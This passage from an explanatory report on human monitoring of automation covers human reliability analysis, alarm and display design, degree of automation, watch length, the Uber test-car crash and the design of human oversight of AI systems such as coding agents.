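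The study can't show which predictions were right for easy events, because when none of 14 crews fails, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13. The researchers therefore also ranked the events by how much difficulty the crews had. Taken together, the predictions put the four hardest burst-tube events in the right order, but many individual analyses did not rank the events correctly.

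Some of the disagreement came from the analysts rather than the methods. Two teams used SPAR-H but treated misleading indicators differently. One counted them as a source of complexity and the other as a fault in the display, for which SPAR-H allows a much larger multiplier. The factor of five from the worked example raises a diagnosis value of 0.01 to 0.05, while the factor of 50 that SPAR-H provides for missing parts of a display raises it to 0.5. The teams also disagreed about whether following a procedure involves diagnosis, which changes the base value by a factor of ten, and both could find support in the guidance.

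A single pair of teams isn't enough to separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. *Lessons learned from the US HRA empirical study*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, describes a smaller American study meant to confirm and extend the earlier results on a US plant's simulator. Its designers planned to have several teams apply the same method so that they could compare analysts directly. The NRC later made reducing disagreement between analysts one of the goals of a version of IDHEAS for reactors operating at power.

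The international study also tested whether one failure leads to another. In the harder version of the lost-water scenario, two of the three steam generators had faulty level readings. Seven of the ten crews with usable results failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. The level trends were on display, but crews were absorbed in trying to restore the water supply. All seven then started the cooling in time to protect the reactor core.

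Most teams had used THERP's dependence model or something like it and predicted a much higher chance of a second failure. At high dependence, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, so the chance of seven successes would have been under 1%. At moderate dependence, the chance of seven successes could have been as high as 34%. The result is therefore evidence against high dependence but not against the lower levels.

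These crews had new information by the time they acted because conditions in the plant had changed. A second person who looks at the same faulty reading a minute after the first has no new information. Analysts using the NRC's newer model of dependence account for this by assessing how the first failure changes the circumstances of later actions.

### What a rough estimate can show

Critics object that much of the evidence comes from older control rooms. An error rate for reading a row of dials may not apply to someone who has to find the right page on a computer screen, and is even less likely to apply to someone reviewing an AI agent's work. An analyst starting from SPAR-H's error rate of 0.01 for diagnosis would have needed multipliers with a product of about 60 to predict the 61% failure rate for silent defects in the coding experiment.

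The multipliers and the decision to multiply them are also partly matters of judgement. If stress doubles the chance of a miss and complexity multiplies it by five, both together might not multiply it by ten. With a base of 0.01, adding the separate increases gives 0.06, while multiplying gives 0.1. Multiplying can also give a probability above 1 (0.01 × 50 × 5 × 2 = 5), so analysts need a further rule to keep the result below 1. IDHEAS combines its factors differently, and the NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the technical basis for it.

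A more fundamental objection is that the assessment in effect gives unforeseen faults a probability of zero, since they have no row in the task table and no branch in the event tree. More accurate estimates for the existing branches would not correct this.

Defenders reply that even a rough estimate is useful if it is explicit, because it shows which steps safety depends on. Sandia National Laboratories, which produced the THERP handbook, says the handbook's second purpose is to help users recognise equipment, procedures and practices that invite error, so that they can consider improvements. In the leaking-valve example, halving the chance of missing the leak would reduce the total chance of failure from 0.102 to 0.052, while eliminating every error in closing the other valve would reduce it only to 0.1. A plant manager can see from this that a clearer leak indicator would improve safety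 more than practice with the valve.

That conclusion would still hold if the analyst had overestimated the chance of missing the leak by a factor of ten, but not by a factor of 100. Errors of that size are possible, given how far the predictions in the international study differed. But for the hardest events, analysts mostly underestimated the chance of failure, so noticing the leak is probably even more important than the example suggests.

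The reply fails if the analyst leaves noticing the fault out of the tree, as the team that predicted 0.025 did. The tree would then contain only closing the valve, and the manager would spend the money on practising that. The NRC study recommends that analysts always examine and quantify both diagnosis and execution. An organisation that can plant only a few dozen faults should use them to test the diagnosis step that contributes most to the total, where a measured miss rate can replace the least certain number in the tree.

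## Designing the interface from the assessment

A miss rate shows that a monitoring step needs attention, but not what to change. If half of a plant's operators miss a leaking valve, the plant could add an indicator, redraw an existing one, encourage people to speak up sooner or install an alarm. The right fix depends on why the operators missed the leak, so the assessor has to know what the interface showed them and measure sensitivity, the criterion and latency separately.

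### Matching the change to the finding

| What the assessment finds | What to change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fault has no visible sign | Add information | Show reactor operators the balance of material in a steam drum |
| Low sensitivity (d′) | Make the display more telling | Mark the thrust an aircraft needs beside the thrust it has |
| Strict criterion (high *c*) | Give feedback or change the costs | Tell code reviewers which planted faults they approved |
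| Detection comes too late | Add a prediction or an alert | Show what the airspeed will be in ten seconds |

The steam drum example comes from Anokhin (2017), who worked on the RBMK, a Soviet reactor design. Operators had to work out the balance of material in the drum by comparing and combining other readings. Anokhin designed a display that makes comparing, combining and predicting easier. In trials at nuclear plants, reaction times, error rates and mental load fell considerably.

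In the throttle failure, the thrust reading already shows that the engines are idling, but the pilot has to remember how much thrust this descent normally needs. Marking that level on the display would let the pilot compare the two directly instead of relying on memory.

People who recognise faults but hesitate to report them may need feedback instead. Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, describe feedback about missed targets as a critical cue for adjusting how one searches, but one that people at work seldom get. As a substitute, they tried marking the areas a person had already looked at, but this did not help. Planted faults can supply the missing feedback. An employer should use them to show people only their misses, because constant feedback can make people even more reluctant to report. The employer could also make false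 alarms less disruptive, for instance by letting a reviewer pass a doubtful edit to a colleague without delaying the project. Either change will probably increase false alarms as well as hits.

When pilots detect a problem too late, a display that predicts what will happen can give them more time. After the throttle failure, the airspeed takes five seconds to fall from 140 knots to the edge of its tolerance at 135. An arrow showing the predicted speed ten seconds ahead would point to 130 as soon as the aircraft began losing a knot a second. However, gusts would make the arrow jump about, and smoothing its movement would delay its response by some of those five seconds.

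If a monitor's criterion looks strict only because they don't have time to check every item, the solution may be to change staffing or duties rather than the display.

### The nuclear regulator's review model

NUREG-0711, the NRC's guidance for reviewing control rooms, covers every stage from deciding what people should do to testing whether they can do it. The first version, the NRC's *Human factors engineering program review model* (1994), had ten elements and called for a structured, top-down analysis of the plant. The third revision, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), has 12 elements. NRC staff use them to review companies that apply for construction permits, operating licences or changes to a licence.

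The leaking relief valve shows how the elements fit together. The company organises its design programme and reviews operating experience, including earlier leaks at similar plants. In function allocation, it decides whether a machine, a person or both should detect the leak and close the valve behind it. If operators get the job, task analysis establishes what they need to see and how soon they must act. The company then works out how many operators it needs and what qualifications they need, and identifies the human actions that matter most to safety. This last element replaced the one that *NUREG-0711, Rev. 2* called human reliability analysis.

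The company designs the displays, procedures and training only after the task analysis. It then verifies that the displays include everything the analysis called for, and validates the design by putting crews in a simulator to see whether the people, displays and procedures work together. Finally, it checks that the finished control room matches the design, and it continues to monitor human performance once the plant is running.

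If crews miss the leak in the simulator, designers can work backwards through this record. They may find that the task analysis didn't include an indicator, or that the indicator exists but looks normal during a leak. They may also conclude that the company should have given the job to a machine.

The model is for reviewing a design process, so a company can satisfy many of its criteria without knowing which of two displays is better. Validation can show which is better, but few crews are available for it. Even if six crews all catch the leak, the true miss rate could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05).

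### Ecological displays

Conventional control-room displays often show a diagram of the pipes and pumps with a number beside each. Ecological interface design starts from an abstraction hierarchy and shows the constraints on the process, such as the balance of mass or energy. For the automatic landing, an ecological display might show how fast the aircraft is losing energy beside the expected rate, which would reveal the throttle failure as soon as the speed began to fall.

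Because the same constraints apply whatever has gone wrong, the display should help most with faults that nobody anticipated. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues tested this in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (2008), with six licensed crews in a nuclear simulator at Halden. The crews used three kinds of display: a computerised version of the plant's old panels, an improved version with small trend graphs, and an ecological one. Plant procedures could resolve the problem in half of the scenarios but not in the rest.

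A process expert gave each operator up to three points for each action on a list drawn up in advance. Operators scored markedly higher with the ecological displays in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm, but only in the scenarios without a suitable procedure. After the alarms started, the type of display made little difference. Lau and colleagues had expected the ecological displays to help operators handle unfamiliar problems as well as notice them.

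The result supports using ecological displays to monitor for unanticipated faults, but the evidence is limited. Each crew worked with each combination of display and scenario type once, so each average is based on six scores. The scores combine several aspects of performance, so they don't show how many faults the operators caught or how many false alarms they raised. The researchers also adjusted the scores for workload, which the displays may have changed.

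Other comparisons have had mixed results. In a long-term experiment reported in *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance*, people with an ecological interface generally detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately than people with a conventional diagram, although individuals differed substantially. But *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*, a review, describes an ecological display for anaesthetists that made performance worse. Three people with the new display failed to identify simulated blood loss, which everyone with the standard monitor identified. Eye tracking showed that eight participants had stopped using the standard monitor altogether, and that hardly anyone paid attention to some parts of the new display. The designers removed some of those parts and made the ones people used more prominent.

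A sensible plant would therefore add an ecological display without removing the conventional ones, and check that operators still consult both.

### Alarms for rare faults

An alarm that catches nearly every instance of a rare fault will usually be wrong when it sounds. *Sensor Modality Versus Pretraining for Recognising Bed-Exit–Relevant Postural Transitions* tests a program that uses a wearable motion sensor to recognise when someone is getting out of bed. The program scores 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The last column of the table below assumes that a hospital patient gets up once every two hours.

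| Alarm threshold | Bed exits caught | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 94% | 4.0 | 11% |
| 0.35 | 93% | 2.9 | 14% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 2.2 | 17% |
| 0.70 | 87% | 0.7 | 38% |

A sleeping patient may move less than the people in the recordings, so a ward might get fewer false alarms than this. But even at the strictest threshold, most alarms would call a nurse to the bedside unnecessarily.

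Separate alarms also add up. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulates warnings that a patient's symptoms will get worse. When each symptom had its own alarm, set to go off before 10% of treatments, at least one alarm went off before 36% of treatments. The nausea alarm was right 28.5% of the time and caught about a third of cases. Using a single risk threshold for all symptoms reduced the total to 10% of treatments, but the system then gave no warnings about nausea or anxiety. A designer who limits the total number of alarms should check which faults no longer trigger one.

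Designers accept false alarms because they fear misses more. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, most safety alarms go off at the slightest deviation, and the many false ones can make operators slower and less likely to respond. The psychologist Joachim Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (assuming all is well while it is silent). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* explains that false alarms reduce compliance and missed faults reduce reliance. An assessor who finds that operators ignore an alarm should therefore look at its false alarms first.

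Operators don't always respond this way. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored warnings that included false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Some earlier simulator studies also found similar compliance at different false-alarm rates. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek found in 2014 that people who could look at the raw data checked most alarms from an unreliable system instead of ignoring them. Giving operators quick access to the data behind an alarm may therefore help as much as making the alarm more accurate.

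A likelihood alarm has three or more stages, each representing a different probability of a real fault. Suppose Ana responds to an alarm with a d′ of 2.49 and a single threshold at 0.40, and 7% of its flags are real faults. If the alarm instead shows red for anything beyond a second threshold at 0.92 and amber for the other flags, about 17% of the red flags are real, compared with 2.5% of the amber ones. Ana can investigate the red flags first and spend less time on the amber ones.

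The evidence favours three stages over a single sensitive alarm. Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019) report that earlier studies found people responded more distinctly to the different stages and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. It is less clear that a fourth stage helps, because people might simplify the task by treating the two lowest stages alike (Zirk et al., 2019). The thresholds matter too. If Ana's alarm showed amber for everything down to −0.65, fewer than 1% of about 2,600 amber flags would be real, and she would probably learn to ignore the colour.

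### Displays for checking AI output

A display can help people check AI output by taking them quickly to the evidence. *Meet Your New Colle(AI)gue* (Braun, Greve and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment by researchers at Göttingen and TU Dresden in which 187 people, mostly students, played recruiters. An AI system had copied 50 pieces of information from five CVs, and participants had to find its mistakes. About half the participants saw coloured marks and lines linking each piece of information to its place in the CV, along with how certain the AI was.

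Participants found 93.2% of the errors with these links and 88.1% without them, so the links reduced misses by more than 40%. They found 87.7% of the errors when there were five and 93.8% when there were 20, as research on rare targets would suggest. Showing the information in small batches made no clear difference overall, but it seemed to help when errors were rare, where detection rose from 84.4% to 90.6%.

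The experiment can't show whether the links improved sensitivity, because Braun and colleagues counted only hits. In addition, the AI stated low certainty only when the information was wrong, so participants could have found errors by looking for low numbers, without checking the CV. A real system sometimes states high certainty when it is wrong. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* (2023), also from TU Dresden, describes two online experiments on checking extracted information. Both the design of the display and what people learned before the task affected how well they detected errors.

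People who oversee AI often want explanations of its decisions. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many checked every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Among other things, they asked for more insight into how the AI made its decisions. Gaube and colleagues suggest that effective oversight may require explanations and information about uncertainty.

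But explanations can make people worse at detecting the AI's errors. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to different groups, which averaged 72 people each. The table shows people's accuracy on the 280 sentences the assistant was least confident about.

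| What people saw | When the assistant's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Those plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |
| All of that plus a confidence score | 84% | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Only the search results with quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The quotations may have been accurate and relevant even when the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from them. Showing two AI explanations, one for and one against the sentence's accuracy, neither helped nor did harm.

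Other recent studies mostly agree that showing people an AI system's answer is risky. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online participants made more mistakes when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none, whether the suggestion was a bare label or came with written reasons or highlighted text. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), help that showed people the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but neither significantly raised nor lowered it on questions the AI got wrong. The paper calls this contrast overreliance, although people with the AI's help did at least as well as people without it.

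*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research that may explain why some displays help and others don't. People use an explanation to catch mistakes if it makes checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A coloured line pointing to the right place in a CV makes checking easier, but three fluent paragraphs supporting a verdict may take longer to check than to accept. A tool for reviewing a coding agent's edits should therefore show the relevant requirement and test results before the agent's explanation of why the edit is correct.

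### When an aid hides the faults it doesn't mark

An aid that highlights likely faults can help people catch those faults but make them more likely to miss others. Radiologists have long used software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, notes that these marks help when they are correct but make searches less accurate when they are wrong.

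Some loss is to be expected even from an ideal reviewer, because an item without a mark really is less likely to be faulty. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and a criterion of 0, which suits the base rate and the costs. The employer adds an aid that marks 80% of faults and 20% of sound items, using independent evidence. The reviewer should now demand less evidence for marked items and more for unmarked ones:

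| | No aid | Marked items | Unmarked items | All items with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 84% | 95% | 62% | 89% |
| Sound items reported | 16% | 38% | 5% | 11% |

With the aid, the reviewer catches more faults overall and raises fewer false alarms, but detection of unmarked faults has dropped by 22 percentage points. If the system later develops new kinds of fault that the aid doesn't recognise, the share of faults it marks may fall. Once that share is below about two-thirds, a reviewer who hasn't adjusted will catch fewer faults than with no aid.

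A designer can reduce the loss by changing when the marks appear. In Kunar's study, people who searched each image themselves before seeing the marks missed fewer targets overall than people who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. Letting people choose whether to see the marks worked less well, because few chose to see them.

An overall hit rate would hide the drop in the example, so a retest has to score marked and unmarked faults separately. Each fault should appear with a mark for some reviewers, without a mark for others, and with no aid for the rest. Comparing marked and unmarked faults only within the group that has the aid could mislead, because the faults an aid overlooks may be harder for people too. If reviewers with the aid catch an unmarked fault less often than reviewers without the aid, the aid is probably drawing attention or suspicion away from that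 fault. The test also needs false marks on some items that have no fault, to show whether people report whatever the aid highlights.

Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, used a suitable mix of images. Of their 180 chest X-rays, 120 showed a lung nodule or mass. They set the software's boxes to 80% sensitivity and specificity, so about 24 abnormal images would have no correct box and about 12 normal ones would have a false box. They also tracked the eyes of the three radiologists who read the images, which can help show whether a reader still searches outside the boxes.

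Twenty-four unmarked faults are barely enough to test one person. A fall from 84% to 62% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points, so the assessor should combine results from several reviewers. The assessor should also repeat the test after people have had more practice. In Jain and colleagues' first comparison, showing people the assistant's full output made no significant difference to their overall accuracy. In a later round, when the same pool of people had become better at checking facts unaided, showing them the full output made them less accurate.

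## Designing the monitor's role from the assessment

If people still miss too many faults with a better display, the organisation has to change the job. It can give the machine less to do, give each person fewer systems to watch, shorten the watch, change the training or give people more power to intervene. The assessment should guide the choice. A hit rate that falls during the watch is a reason to shorten it, but someone who sees the fault and can't stop the machine needs the power to do so.

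### How much to automate

A designer can automate four stages of a task: gathering information, working out what it means, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the leaking relief valve, a computer could highlight the changing readings, diagnose the leak, recommend closing the valve behind it, or close that valve itself. The degree of automation is higher when the computer does more of this work.

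Many researchers expect more automation to improve results while it works and worsen them when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this by combining 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They used Kendall's tau, which is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase.

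| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload | 12 | −0.24 |

The trade-off looked steepest where automation began to choose actions. Six experiments compared systems that chose actions with systems that did not, and their results averaged +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch's team therefore advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a bad takeover would be a serious concern.

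That advice rests on less evidence than the −0.90 suggests. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the group of Dietrich Manzey, one of the four authors. Tau also shows the direction of an effect but not its size. "Breakdown" meant that the automation stopped and people had to do the task by hand, so the figure doesn't directly show whether a monitor would notice automation that keeps running but does the wrong thing.

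Most of the participants were students, and the trade-off may not hold for experts in complex jobs. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. In an earlier exchange, they had argued that simple and complex systems differ in kind, so designers shouldn't expect to predict performance in one from data on the other.

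The defenders replied in the same journal. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues argued in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the failure in the simulator was a valve that didn't close, while the crews' automated procedures kept working. More help from a working aid could well make a valve failure easier to handle. They also objected that the measure of situation awareness covered which readings were important but not their values, that the study didn't measure routine performance, and that eight crews per condition might be too few to reveal a difference. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

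The objection about the valve is convincing, so the nuclear study doesn't refute the trade-off. But the trade-off still has little support from studies of experts doing realistic work, and Wickens and colleagues concede that its application to such settings is an open question. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, 2026) considers it equally open for generative AI, whose users mostly have no training and no fixed task. A designer should treat the trade-off as a reason to test what happens when the automation fails, not as a formula for choosing how much to automate.

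Such a test should also include failures of the simpler aids. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people in an air traffic control simulation who had both a more advanced form of automation and a simpler aid that highlighted aircraft that might conflict. The results suggest that the highlighting helps when the more advanced automation fails, as long as the highlighting stays reliable. If both fail, having both could make detection worse, because people rely on the highlights to decide where to look.

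### Responsibility without authority

Automating a task can create work that no job description includes. The aerospace engineer Amy Pritchett and her colleagues distinguish the authority to carry out a task from responsibility for its outcome. When a machine has the authority but a person has the responsibility, the person has to find out what the machine did, monitor it and perhaps intervene. *Measuring human-automation function allocation* lists this mismatch as one of eight problems that designers can measure. *Modeling human-automation function allocation* points out that dividing tasks among people and machines also creates work in coordinating them.

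Suppose a company lets a coding agent release small updates by itself, but an engineer is responsible for any that break the product. If the agent releases 40 updates a day and the engineer needs six minutes to check each one, checking them takes four hours. A staffing plan that lists only who carries out each task would show the engineer as free for the whole day.

The engineer also needs enough time to use their authority. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation. At level 5 the computer acts only if the operator approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action within a set time. If the operator isn't paying attention, the action therefore goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5. Suppose operators take 20 seconds on average to judge a proposed action, with a standard deviation of five seconds,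 and the computer waits 15 seconds. If their times follow a bell curve, they will finish only about 16% of their judgements in time to veto the action.

In both Gulf wars, US Army crews used the Patriot missile system against ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode, with operators monitoring. The system stopped missiles, but it also misclassified friendly forces and attacked them an unacceptable number of times. Hawley and colleagues, at the Army's research laboratory, warned that in air defence and many similar jobs nobody understood well what the supervisor's role consisted of or how to prepare people for it.

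### How many systems one person can watch

Robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can supervise with a quantity called fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can run acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it after that. If a drone can fly by itself for 10 minutes and then needs two minutes of the operator's time, the fan-out is (10 + 2)/2, or six drones. During the 10 minutes that one drone flies unattended, the operator can spend two minutes on each of the other five.

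Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell showed in 2008 that this is too optimistic, because drones also have to wait. The operator may be busy with another drone, may need time to recall what this one was doing, or may not have noticed that it needs help. Adding an average wait of three minutes to the interaction time lowers the fan-out to (10 + 5)/5, or three. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, including waiting times reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness. The reduction was still 36% when the drones were so automated that the operator dealt only with exceptions.

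Fan-out suits machines that need regular instructions better than machines that rarely fail. Suppose the operator of the six drones checks each one for two minutes in every 12, without an alarm, and a fault cannot be corrected after three minutes. The operator can correct a fault only if it starts during a check or in the three minutes before one, which is five minutes in every 12. Even with perfect attention, the operator would find about 58% of faults too late to correct them.

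An assessor should therefore use whichever is shorter, the time the machine can run without instructions or the time left to act after a fault. With three minutes instead of ten, the fan-out is (3 + 2)/2, or 2.5, so the operator should have two drones. A good alarm could raise that number, but then the assessor has to count its misses and false alarms.

### How long a watch should last

Detection falls early in vigilance tests, which is a reason to keep watches to about half an hour. But someone who has just taken over may not yet know what is going on, and shorter watches mean more handovers.

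Suppose a monitor catches 50% of faults while catching up, 85% from then until half an hour into the watch, and 70% after that. If faults are equally likely at any time, the share caught over two hours depends on how long catching up takes:

| Time to catch up | One two-hour watch | Four half-hour watches |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 72% | 79% |
| 15 minutes | 69% | 68% |

Short watches help a good deal in the first case and do slight harm in the second. A security officer screening bags has hardly anything to catch up on, but a plant operator may need a quarter of an hour to get the feel of the process, as Bainbridge's manual operators did. If a plant uses short watches, the next operator should watch alongside the current one before taking over.

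An airline can decide when pilots do their other work, even though they can't change over every half hour. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) describes how US Airways did this. The airline renamed the "pilot not flying" the "pilot monitoring". It told crews to discuss the approach before leaving cruising altitude where possible, and not to let both pilots work on the flight computer at once. In quiet periods the pilots could take turns monitoring, as long as the one who relaxed told the other.

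The airline based these rules partly on a NASA study of 200 incident reports, in which 89% of monitoring errors happened while a pilot was also doing something else, and three-quarters happened during a climb, descent or approach. Pilots may be doing something else most of the time anyway, so these percentages are less informative than they look. The airline's own audits found that crews who discussed the approach after starting down made 1.6 times more errors in the rest of the flight than crews who discussed it earlier. Late briefings may have caused some of those errors, but a crew that was already short of time would also brief late and make more mistakes. When Sumwalt and colleagues wrote, US Airways was still looking for ways to compare monitoring before and after the programme.

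Giving monitors something to do has better experimental support, provided the task is part of what they are monitoring. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulation in which automation handled the engine gauges. Some of them took over the gauges for ten minutes midway through, and once the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than they had before. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) gives similar evidence from 12 professional pilots. They responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer found and identified a target but they controlled the weapon's release than when everything was automatic.

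Extra work that has nothing to do with the automation may make people worse at monitoring it, as steering and fuel management did in the 1993 complacency experiments. An employer who wants to keep a night operator alert should therefore have the operator run part of the process by hand rather than do paperwork.

### Training people to monitor

In their NASA report on pilots' monitoring, Mumaw and colleagues also review training studies from aviation, medicine, air traffic control, driving and sport, where people have to keep up with a changing situation. They conclude that training should aim to improve the situation model. They found that small choices of method affect the results, so an airline can't assume that a course will work because a similar one did.

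They recommend a cycle of concepts, briefing, simulation and debriefing. To prepare for the throttle failure, a pilot could first learn that an autopilot will hold the descent path even if the aircraft loses speed. In the briefing, the crew would agree who watches the thrust and what it should be. They would then fly the approach in a simulator, with the failure on only some runs. In the debriefing, they would compare what they expected, what they looked at and what the aircraft was doing.

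NASA's experiment with planted faults had no untrained group, so it can't show that such training works. Instructors in the US Airways programme also planted faults, occasionally making the simulated autopilot fail in subtle ways, such as not levelling off at the right height. Sumwalt and colleagues report that trainees tended to miss these failures at first, and that by the third session they usually understood why monitoring mattered. They give no hit rates, and trainees could understand this without catching more faults. Instructors also have to limit the number of failures. Too many feel like harassment, according to Sumwalt and colleagues, and a pilot who comes to expect one on every flight is practising for a much higher failure rate than any airline has.

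### One person in a test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the automation failed. In its 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), by then chaired by the same Robert Sumwalt, found that the operator's phone had distracted her throughout the trip and that she looked up about a second before the impact.

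The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian and kept changing its prediction of her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres to prevent unnecessary ones, so the operator heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

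The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause of the crash, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. But the NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and having no adequate way to deal with their complacency.

Uber's decisions had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. About five months earlier, the company had gone from two people in each car to one, who had to watch both the road and a screen of messages about the system. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The company had also disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

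One distracted operator's failure doesn't show how often an attentive operator would fail. But the job combined nearly everything that makes faults hard to catch: long periods with nothing to do, rare hazards, a few seconds to respond and no useful warning. An employer that puts many people in such a job should expect some of them to stop watching, even if most never use a phone while working.

A second operator would have helped to the extent that the two didn't get bored or distracted at the same time. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped more. When Volvo simulated the crash with its safety systems switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo was simulating its own product, but the results suggest that Uber had disabled a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention. After the crash, Uber put a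 second person back in its test cars and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

### People who oversee AI

A job can also be so tedious or pointless that people stop doing it properly. Organisational psychologists study this as part of work design, which covers the tasks, relationships and responsibilities that make up a job. Faas and colleagues applied these ideas in the workshops where psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading. Besides insight into the AI's decisions, participants wanted to understand their responsibilities clearly, contribute meaningfully to the result, and have contact with other overseers and the AI. They then built paper models of the interfaces they would like.

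The researchers combined these wishes with SMART, an existing model of good work, to produce 12 considerations for designers. SMART says that work should be stimulating, allow mastery and autonomy, involve other people and make tolerable demands. The list is a reasonable account of what would make oversight bearable, but the researchers could not measure error detection with a paper interface, and the tasks people enjoy may not help them catch errors. Participants liked checking borderline grades and learning the AI's weaknesses to find undeserved points, both of which could be effective. They also liked concentrating on answers that were easy and pleasant to grade, which could leave the difficult ones unchecked.

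Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to the working day and to the choice of overseers. They argue that scheduled measures such as breaks keep working even when an overseer's judgement has declined. That is a real advantage, because tired people are poor judges of their own work. But they did not test the proposals, and the evidence for each comes mostly from other kinds of monitoring:

| Proposal | Closest evidence | Still untested |
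|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Detection on Mackworth's clock recovered after half an hour off | How often someone reviewing an agent's work needs a break |
| Rotation between work with and without AI | Ten minutes of manual control improved later detection in the 1996 flight simulation | Whether this works when the agent's output is long and varied |
| Shifts that divide a long task among several people | Detection often falls during long watches | How much understanding people lose at each handover |
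| Regular practice without AI | Bainbridge's account of plant operators who lost their skills | How much practice is enough |
| Overseers with expertise in the task | Advanced programmers resolved far more silent defects than beginners | Whether the gap is as large in real projects |
| Overseers who gain nothing from approving the output | An argument about incentives | Whether an outsider knows enough to find the faults |

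The last proposal conflicts with how most people use AI agents. Someone who asks a coding agent for a new feature benefits from approving it and is usually the only person checking it. A separate reviewer would not benefit from approving it, but would know less about what the user wanted, which often determines whether an edit is a fault. A company could have the user check that the feature does what they asked for and the reviewer check whether it endangers anything else.

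An employer could test several of the proposals by planting faults for reviewers to find. For instance, it could randomly assign reviewers to sessions of 30 minutes or two hours and compare their hits and false alarms. Until someone runs such tests, a company that adopts all the proposals can say it has taken sensible precautions, but it won't know whether its overseers catch more faults.

### When no design is good enough

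Sometimes the miss rate stays too high whatever the organisation changes. Suppose a system produces one serious fault every 1,000 hours, and the organisation can tolerate one uncorrected fault every 10,000 hours. The monitor then has to catch 90% of them. If tests show that even well-rested and well-trained people catch only 60%, one fault will get through every 2,500 hours.

The organisation can restrict the automation to conditions in which faults are rarer, slower or less harmful. If restrictions reduced the faults to one every 4,000 hours, people who caught 60% would let one through every 10,000 hours. But people tend to miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer, so they may not keep catching 60%. It may be safer to remove the most harmful actions, for example by letting a coding agent edit software but not release it.

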